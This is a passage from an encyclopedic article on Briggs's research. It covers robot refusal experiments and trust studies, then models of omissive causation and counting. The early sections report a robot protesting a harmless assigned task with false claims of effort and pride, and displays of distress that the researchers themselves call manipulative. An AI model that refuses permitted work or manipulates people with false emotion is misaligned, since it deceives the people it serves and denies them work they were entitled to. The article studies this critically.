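In his December 2016 interview with Mirsky, Briggs said follow-up work was beginning to suggest that people's responses depend on what they infer about the robot's abilities and the social situation. Someone who sees the robot as just a machine may decide that its programming rules the action out, and give up. Someone who credits it with a mind may feel sorry for it, or may see it as a subordinate who has to do the job regardless. If so, the same view of the robot can lead to opposite choices, which would explain why ratings of its mind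 predicted so little.

Some of the data fit this account. In the appearance study, people who spared the tower were much less likely to say the robot was "supposed to" knock it down (3.9 versus 7.7 on a nine-point scale). But they answered after the task and may have been justifying what they had done.

The experiments cannot show whether the robot persuaded people to spare the tower or only got in their way until they gave up, because the script always combined repeated refusal, a stated reason and a show of distress. The difference matters because if the robot was only an obstacle, anyone who knew that a fourth order would work could ignore the protest. A robot that just said "No" three times would have been a useful comparison. Briggs and colleagues did propose removing the crying and adding more protests before the robot obeyed. In the written version, which toned down the distress without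 removing it, 10 of the 11 people who spared the tower cited the robot's reluctance, which fits either explanation.

The experiments also provide weaker evidence about ethics than Briggs and Scheutz claimed. In 2012 they wrote that protest can "promote ethical behavior in human subjects". But knocking over soda cans was the assigned task, and it is hard to see what was wrong with it. The robot appealed to its hard work and its feelings and gave no moral principle. Briggs and Scheutz suggested that later experiments test a principled objection, such as that destroying another agent's property is unethical. They also acknowledged that little was at stake, and doubted that many people would spare the tower if they were paid well to knock down all three.

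### Distress as manipulation

The robot's protest worked partly through false claims. The Nao had placed one can, had not spent a long time building anything and had no pride. The table-edge robot, by contrast, gave its actual reason for refusing. One participant joked about being "marginally more susceptible to robotic emotional manipulation" than expected.

Briggs and Scheutz wrote that a robot's show of distress can upset people, and that a robot that seems to have feelings can encourage a one-sided attachment. Lonely people may be especially prone to this, and may then give a machine the time and care they would otherwise give to someone who can suffer. People might eventually favor a robot's interests over those of a living being. Briggs and Scheutz asked designers to weigh these harms against the harm that a display of distress might prevent. The dilemma would ease if robots displayed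 only states they really had, but Briggs and Scheutz did not expect that to be possible soon.

In 2016 they extended the worry to companies, which might use a robot's relationship with its owner to sell products. This makes the written-protest result more useful, because if a stated reason can work without a sobbing voice, designers may be able to avoid much of the manipulation. But the robot that protested in writing still knelt and displayed a crying face, so none of these experiments tested a stated reason on its own.

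### The public case in 2016

Briggs and Scheutz made the argument to a general audience in "Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us 'No'", which *Scientific American* published online on October 25, 2016, and printed in January 2017 as "The Case for Robot Disobedience". They opened with HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and argued that such stories direct attention to the wrong danger. They were more concerned about simple machines that do damage because people give them bad orders than about superintelligent machines that threaten humanity, which were, "for the time being", "the least of our worries".

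In each of their examples, a robot does as it is told and someone is harmed or left at risk. A distracted owner tells a household robot to pour the olive oil without noticing that it is still beside the hot stove, and the robot starts a fire. A prankster sends a care robot to buy a pizza while the elderly woman it looks after is asleep on a park bench. A man late for work tells his self-driving car to speed up on an icy road. In their article, they offered the five felicity conditions as a checklist for catching such orders, but admitted that a malicious person could have tricked the table-edge robot into a damaging fall.

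Briggs and Scheutz also warned against trusting robots too much. An angry employee who knew the limits of a factory robot's sensors might trick the robot into causing havoc and make it look like a malfunction. They wrote that, for the foreseeable future, robots are tools for which people must take responsibility. They wanted robots to refuse some orders but did not suggest giving them moral authority.

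When Mirsky remarked in 2016 that "for the time being" sounded ominous, Briggs said he had used the phrase to avoid ruling the possibility out. He did not want to say whether the concern was "inherently silly or eminently reasonable". If superintelligence was possible at all, he considered it a longer-term problem. He argued that attention is limited and that robot ethics already had enough immediate problems.

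Briggs's later papers on refusal deal with more immediate problems. In 2025, Briggs and Wasylyshyn wrote that avoiding unethical actions is a key motivation of current AI safety research, but they focused on a more ordinary situation, in which the robot knows something that the person giving the order does not. They call a refusal in this situation "constructive disobedience" when it serves a higher rule or what the person really wants. The icy road in the 2016 article is an example.

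### When to refuse, and what to say

Briggs and colleagues make the argument most fully in *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, a paper they completed in 2021 and published in a 2022 journal issue. Two of the co-authors, Tom Williams and Ryan Blake Jackson of the Colorado School of Mines, had been studying how robots should phrase refusals. The paper begins with Isaac Asimov's 1942 story "Runaround", in which an engineer casually sends a robot to fetch selenium without saying that lives may depend on it. The robot ends up circling the deposit because it cannot both obey the order and protect itself from caustic vapors.

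Briggs and colleagues rewrote the scene with a robot that can object. The robot reports the vapors and says that it would probably complete the task but be damaged. The engineer explains the urgency, and the robot goes ahead. The researchers argued that two partners often begin to sort out a misunderstanding when one of them says "no". They added that few people would mind a robot refusing because it is unable to do something, so the dispute is over which other reasons should justify a refusal.

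Their experiments with the robot Pepper had shown that people judge a refusal partly by whether its harshness fits the request. In the 2021 paper they tried to identify what else should affect the wording, drawing on a theory of blame by Bertram Malle and colleagues. In that theory, people first ask whether someone caused a bad event and whether it was intentional. If it was, they consider the person's reasons, and if not, they ask whether the person should and could have prevented it. A robot that followed this theory would have to estimate how much blame it would deserve for obeying, how much blame the speaker deserves for asking, how much of the speaker's blame it is in a position to express, and how much blame it will receive for refusing.

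A robot's rebuke in front of others may reinforce a norm, but it embarrasses the person being rebuked more than a private one would and may lower the robot's standing in the group. Briggs and colleagues outlined an experiment to study this, with 72 combinations of the request, the reply, the participant's role, and the rank of both the robot and any observers. They also cautioned against having the robot pretend to accept an order and then not carry it out, since this is deceptive and people may stop trusting the robot once they find out.

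People seem to accept a well-founded refusal, at least when they read about one. In *Trusting a Disobedient Robot*, Briggs and Wasylyshyn (2025) followed a preliminary study with a larger one that used several trust questionnaires. They asked 55 volunteers from two Navy research centers to read about two warehouse robots, both told to put down a pallet where it would block an emergency exit. One obeyed, and the other refused and explained why. On a scale from 0 to 5, participants rated the refusing robot's trustworthiness at 3.75 and the obedient one's at 2.84, though they found the refusing robot slightly less predictable.

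The refusal in that story was clearly correct, and the test did not cover robots that refuse when they shouldn't. A separate 2025 study, also titled *When Robots Say No*, tracked trust over the course of a mission. Trust fell at first whenever the robot declined to help, even if it explained why, but recovered better over time if the robot gave an explanation.

In *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, presented at the 2025 AIES conference on AI, ethics and society, Hanson, Briggs and colleagues asked which reasons a robot should give for refusing an order that is both wrong and beyond its abilities. A robot that mentions only its weak motors may seem willing to do wrong, and people may think it could have done the job if it objects only on moral grounds.

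In their videos, a Nao robot stands between a sleeping woman and a person who tells it to do something to her with a cup. The cup is empty or holds water or hot coffee, which varies how wrong the order is. The robot is told to push, drop or throw the cup, which varies how likely the robot is to fail. Each of the 97 participants saw three of the nine combinations and, for each, chose among four replies: a refusal with no reason, one with the moral reason, one with the practical reason, and one with both.

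| Preferred reply | Choices (of 291) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Moral reason only | 132 | 45% |
| Both reasons | 126 | 43% |
| No reason | 20 | 7% |
| Practical reason only | 13 | 4% |

The moral reason appeared in almost nine out of ten preferred replies. People who preferred the combined reply often wanted as much detail as possible, or thought the practical reason would discourage the person from asking again. Others felt the practical reason weakened the moral one, because the robot's ability to throw should not affect whether it scalds someone.

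The pattern hardly changed with the contents of the cup or the difficulty of the action. However, Hanson and colleagues pointed out that participants rated even the mildest order fairly wrong, at 4.7 out of 7 on average, so the result may not apply to trivial offenses. Participants had also read about the robot's physical limits beforehand, which made the practical reason less informative to them than it would be to a stranger.

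Hanson and colleagues recommended that robots always give the moral reason and add the practical one selectively. The 2015 refusal system would need changes to do this, because it checks whether the robot knows how to carry out an order before it checks whether the robot should, and it stops at the first failure. If an order were both unfamiliar and wrong, the robot would say only that it did not know how to carry it out.

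## Studies and models of human reasoning at the Naval Research Laboratory

People often explain events by what is absent, as the robot at the edge of the table did when it refused to walk because "there is no support ahead." How people reason from such explanations became one of Briggs's main subjects at NRL.

At Tufts, Briggs had mostly built systems separately from running experiments. At NRL, he and his colleagues started from a theory of how people arrive at an answer, sometimes written as a working program, and compared its predictions with the answers people gave. Writing a theory as a program requires spelling out every step, though people may still take different steps.

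### Causes that don't happen

People easily understand sentences about omissive causation, such as "not eating lunch causes hunger", and draw conclusions from them. Psychologists therefore have to explain how the mind represents an omission, even though some philosophers deny that omissive causation is causation, because they think causes have to be events.

Briggs and his colleagues explain it with mental models, small mental simulations that each represent one possibility a statement allows. The approach, known as the model theory, comes from the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird. Bello and Khemlani (2015), in *A model-based theory of omissive causation*, extended it to omissions before Briggs joined the laboratory. They treated an omission as a negated event, which gives the following possibilities:

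| Lunch | Result | "Not eating lunch causes hunger" | The same sentence with "enables" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not eaten | Hungry | Allowed | Allowed |
| Not eaten | Not hungry | Ruled out | Allowed |
| Eaten | Not hungry | Allowed | Allowed |
| Eaten | Hungry for another reason | Allowed | Usually ruled out |

According to the model theory, people first think of skipping lunch and then being hungry. They often stop there because each further possibility takes up working memory. With more effort, they think of eating lunch and not being hungry, and then of eating lunch and still being hungry. The first possibility is the same for "causes" and "enables", so people who don't consider the others may confuse the two.

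Wolff, Barbey and Hausknecht (2010) had proposed a different account, the force theory. In their example, a jack holds up a car, a man pushes the jack away, and the car falls. They argued that the lack of a jack causes the fall because the man prevents the jack from preventing it. The theory represents each influence as a vector, an arrow with a direction and a size, and combines the arrows to get the result. According to the theory, only some of the things that fail to happen count as causes, because a force must have been removed or people must have expected one that never came. Wolff and colleagues supported the theory with three experiments in which people classified animations, and a fourth on which causal expressions mean the same thing.

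Simon Stephan and colleagues proposed the contrast theory in 2017. They suggested that people run something like a physics simulation of what happened and compare it with what would have happened otherwise. Under this theory, someone who hears the lunch sentence should think of two possibilities by default: skipping lunch and being hungry, and eating lunch and not being hungry.

### Testing the three theories

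In *Mental models and omissive causation* (2018), Bello and colleagues reported four experiments that supported the model theory's distinction between omissive causes and omissive enabling conditions. These results count against the force theory, which explains both as double preventions and so predicts that people will often confuse them.

The contrast theory was harder to rule out. In an experiment from a manuscript with nearly the same title, Briggs and colleagues gave people a sentence of the form "not A causes B" and asked which combinations were possible. Participants accepted "not A and B" 98% of the time and the contrasting "A and not B" 83% of the time. They may have thought of the contrast automatically, or accepted it only after thinking of the omission.

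Bello, Wasylyshyn and colleagues, in *Contrasts in reasoning about omissions* (2017), ran two experiments to find out. In the first, 30 people drew conclusions from pairs of statements, such as that a lack of vitamin C causes scurvy and that a certain sailor does not have scurvy. It follows that the sailor does not lack vitamin C. This is easier to see for someone who already has "vitamin C and no scurvy" in mind, so if omissions bring contrasts to mind, people should do better with them than with ordinary causes. They did worse, getting 55% of such problems right with omissions and 72% with ordinary causes. But negation generally makes reasoning harder, which could have hidden a small advantage.

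The second experiment was more direct. Thirty-one people read sentences such as "The absence of a particular preservative causes a substance to decay" and built a list of what was possible from drop-down menus. For omissive causes, the results were:

| Possibility | Listed | Listed first | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent, decays | 85% | 48% | 14.6 s |
| Present, does not decay | 69% | 26% | 18.5 s |
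| Present, decays | 47% | 26% | 15.7 s |
| Absent, does not decay | 19% | 0% | 26.3 s |

As the model theory predicts, people listed the omission and its effect more often than the contrast, and more often listed them first. They also listed "present, decays" on 47% of trials, although the contrast theory does not include this possibility.

The results fit the model theory less well than this suggests. The possibility that the theory predicts people will think of first came first on fewer than half the trials, whereas for ordinary causes it came first on all of them. People also listed "present, decays" faster than the contrast, although the theory predicts the opposite, and the overall trend in the times fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

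Some participants may have read "absence" as "presence". If they did so on the 26% of trials that began with "present, decays", and otherwise followed the pattern they showed for ordinary causes, they would have listed "present, decays" on about 49% of trials and "absent, does not decay" on about 24%. These figures are not far from the observed 47% and 19%, so misreading could explain a good part of the evidence for a third possibility. But the results would still conflict with the contrast theory's limit of two, because people listed the equivalent third possibility on 31% of trials with ordinary causes, where there was no negation to miss.

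The force theory has a different weakness. Its vectors don't represent time, so it cannot explain why people who are told that not doing homework caused a student to fail infer that the missed homework came first. In *Neither the time nor the place* (2019), Briggs and colleagues tested whether people draw such inferences, using invented spells and diseases so that background knowledge would not influence the answers.

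Fifty people read statements such as "Not casting allimon caused Peter to have kandersa disease" and said whether one event occurred before the other. For omissions and ordinary causes combined, they answered "yes" 64% of the time when the question put the cause first and 8% when it put the effect first. Briggs and colleagues initially found that the order mattered somewhat less for omissions (p = 0.02), but the difference was no longer statistically significant in a stricter analysis (p = 0.22).

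Another 50 people filled in a blank between the two events with "before", "after" or "and also". They chose the word that put the cause first nearly 80% of the time. They chose "and also", which doesn't specify an order, on 14% of omissive problems and 4% of ordinary ones, but the difference was not significant.

These answers show that people place omissions in time relative to their effects, but not that people think an omission ends before its effect begins, because "during" was not an option. A lack of predatory fish that causes an algal bloom, for example, presumably lasts through the bloom. Many philosophers hold that omissions have no location in time, so Briggs and colleagues also considered whether the participants were mistaken. They noted that "When did she not do her homework?" seems a sensible question while "Where did she not do her homework?" seems bizarre, and left open why.

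In *Much Ado About Nothing*, Khemlani, Bello and colleagues (2021) combined the arguments against both rival theories. They acknowledged that supporters of the force theory could add a way to track time, but thought this would be an arbitrary fix. They found double prevention plausible but objected to the vectors. Their three experiments were the two on time order and the preservative study from 2017, with added results for enabling conditions. The 2017, 2019 and 2021 papers therefore report seven experiments but only four sets of data, from 161 people.

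None of this explains which absences people single out as causes. When roses die because a gardener didn't water them, nobody blames the Queen of England, who didn't water them either. One explanation is that people pick out omissions that break a norm, such as a duty to water the plants. Henne, Bello and colleagues, without Briggs, tested this explanation against the model theory in *Norms and the meaning of omissive enabling conditions*. They showed 796 people diagrams of a music machine and asked whether a wire not touching a battery "causes" or "allows" the music. When the diagrams fitted only "allows", 74% chose that word, compared with 54% when the diagrams fitted both words. Whether the wire was supposed to touch the battery made little difference overall (68% versus 62%), though it mattered somewhat when the diagrams were ambiguous. The model theory thus helps explain what people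 mean by "causes" and "allows", but norms may affect which omission they blame.

### A program for causal reasoning

Briggs and Khemlani, in *A cognitively plausible algorithm for causal inference* (2019), turned the model theory into a program that draws conclusions from two causal statements. Suppose habituation causes seriation, and seriation prevents methylation. Most people conclude that habituation prevents methylation, without needing to know what the words mean. The program reaches the same conclusion as follows:

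1. **List the possibilities.** The first statement allows habituation with seriation, seriation without habituation, and neither. The second allows seriation without methylation, neither, and methylation without seriation.
2. **Decide how many to use.** The program may use only the first possibility for each statement or draw on the full list.
3. **Combine them.** It joins every pair that agrees about seriation. The full lists give four combinations:

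| Habituation | Seriation | Methylation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | No |
| No | No | No |
| No | No | Yes |

4. **Drop the middle term.** Without seriation, the second and third rows are identical, so three possibilities remain: habituation without methylation, neither, and methylation without habituation.
5. **Look up the result.** These are exactly the possibilities for "habituation prevents methylation". They are also the possibilities for "not habituating enables methylation".
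6. **Choose an answer.** The first statement was about habituation happening, so the program keeps the conclusion about habituation happening: habituation prevents methylation.

If the program uses only the first possibility for each statement, it gets a single combination: habituation and seriation without methylation. This combination also leads to "prevents".

The program behaves randomly mainly at the second step. The parameter ε sets the probability that it draws on the full lists, and λ sets the average number of possibilities it samples for each statement. The actual number varies between runs, following a Poisson distribution. Briggs and Khemlani compared versions that sampled possibilities at random with versions that took them in the order the model theory predicts. They also compared the rule in step 6 with a random choice among matching answers.

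Briggs and Khemlani collected human data by replicating and extending an experiment by Wolff and Barbey (2015), who had asked people to select from ten possible conclusions. They gave the same 32 problems to 50 people but had them build a single conclusion from menus. They then ran each version of the program 100 times per problem at each of 300 parameter settings.

The best version used the predicted order and the rule in step 6. Its answers correlated with people's at r = 0.75, so it accounted for about 56% of the variation. The other three versions had correlations between 0.65 and 0.71. In the best version, ε was 1.0 and λ was 0.8, so the program always had the full lists available but would have sampled more than one possibility for a statement less than a fifth of the time. This agrees with the theory's claim that people usually reason from one possibility. However, a Poisson distribution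 with an average of 0.8 gives zero about 45% of the time, and Briggs and Khemlani do not explain what the program does then.

The fit is less convincing than the correlation may make it seem. Briggs and Khemlani used the same answers to choose the version, set its parameters and measure its success, so the program might do worse on new problems. They also did not test a force-theory program against the same answers, although Wolff and Barbey had designed the problems to test that theory. Two programs can also give the same answers by different steps. The program's answers match those of a group, but some people in the group could each reason in their own consistent way, with no element of chance.

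From the premises that X causes Y and that Y causes Z not to happen, the program often produces the conclusion that X prevents Z. This is logically reasonable, but people seldom put it that way. To explain this difference, Briggs and Khemlani suggested that people may use a different rule for choosing an answer, or may consider more possibilities.

### Attention and counting

Briggs used the same approach to study how people judge the number of objects in view. People recognize the number quickly and accurately up to about four, which psychologists call subitizing. Beyond that they have to count, which is slower, or estimate. Experiments have shown that distraction makes subitizing worse, though researchers had long thought it happened before attention was involved.

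*A Computational Model of the Role of Attention in Subitizing and Enumeration* (Briggs, Bridewell and Bello, 2017) presents a model that explains why subitizing, the recognition of small numbers of objects without counting, is fast and why it needs attention. The model runs on ARCADIA, a system by Bridewell and Bello in which attention selects one item every 25 milliseconds. It stores up to four objects in visual short-term memory and determines their number directly. For each additional object, it has to simulate silently saying the next number and keep track of which objects it has counted.

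The model takes 375 milliseconds to report one object and 50 more for each additional object up to four. Each object after that adds roughly 250 to 350 milliseconds. Its times closely matched those of 22-year-olds in a 1996 study (r² = 0.990). A high correlation is easy to achieve here, since a straight line fitted to the model's own times would have an r² of about 0.91. The slowdown after four objects also follows from the memory limit that Briggs and colleagues built in. But they took that limit and the speed of silent speech from earlier research, which makes the match more persuasive than if they had tuned both to these data.

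They also simulated an experiment in which dots appeared for 200 milliseconds while people compared the lines of a cross. The model can take eight steps in that time. The comparison uses four, which leaves enough time to store two dots. This would explain why people who noticed the dots without expecting them reported one or two almost perfectly but were right less than 25% of the time when there were more. When the model had to do both tasks deliberately, it spent the remaining time on a rough estimate and made mistakes with two dots, unlike the people in the experiment.

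In *Attentional Strategies and the Transition From Subitizing to Estimation in Numerosity Perception* (2023), Briggs, Lovett and colleagues proposed that people combine exact recognition and estimation to get the most precise answer the time allows. They used two simulations to defend the traditional view that the mind has separate exact and approximate representations of number, with attention coordinating them. In *Limited Information-Processing Capacity in Vision Explains Number Psychophysics*, Cheyette, Wu and Piantadosi argue instead that many of the same effects, including subitizing, arise because vision can encode only limited information about where objects are. Briggs and colleagues showed that a model with two representations can reproduce the main findings, but they did not establish that the mind needs both.

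### Describing objects and asking about them

People's descriptions of things also depend on what they can count at a glance. Someone pointing out one group of objects among several might mention how many it contains, but probably not if counting them would take too long. Briggs and Harner modeled this in *Generating Quantified Referring Expressions with Perceptual Cost Pruning* (2019). Their program first removes any information about quantity that a person could not perceive within a time limit. A standard algorithm then chooses what to mention from the rest, in a fixed order of preference. The extra step made the program's descriptions more like people's, and the two matched in most cases.

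The 2019 program started from a list of facts about the scene. In a 2020 paper he wrote alone, Briggs replaced the list with a simulation of visual attention that builds its knowledge step by step from raw images. The new version produced the same descriptions, so it was no better at predicting what people say, but it gave a fuller account of how they might arrive at it.

In 2021 work with Tufts on asking questions, Briggs, Scheutz, Felix Gervits, Antonio Roque and Matthew Marge collected the conversations from the virtual tool-sorting task as the Human-Robot Dialogue Learning (HuRDL) Corpus. They labeled the questions by form and content to help developers improve the questions robots ask. The corpus records what people ask when they are in the robot's position. A robot may need to ask different questions because it can lack everyday knowledge that all the participants had.
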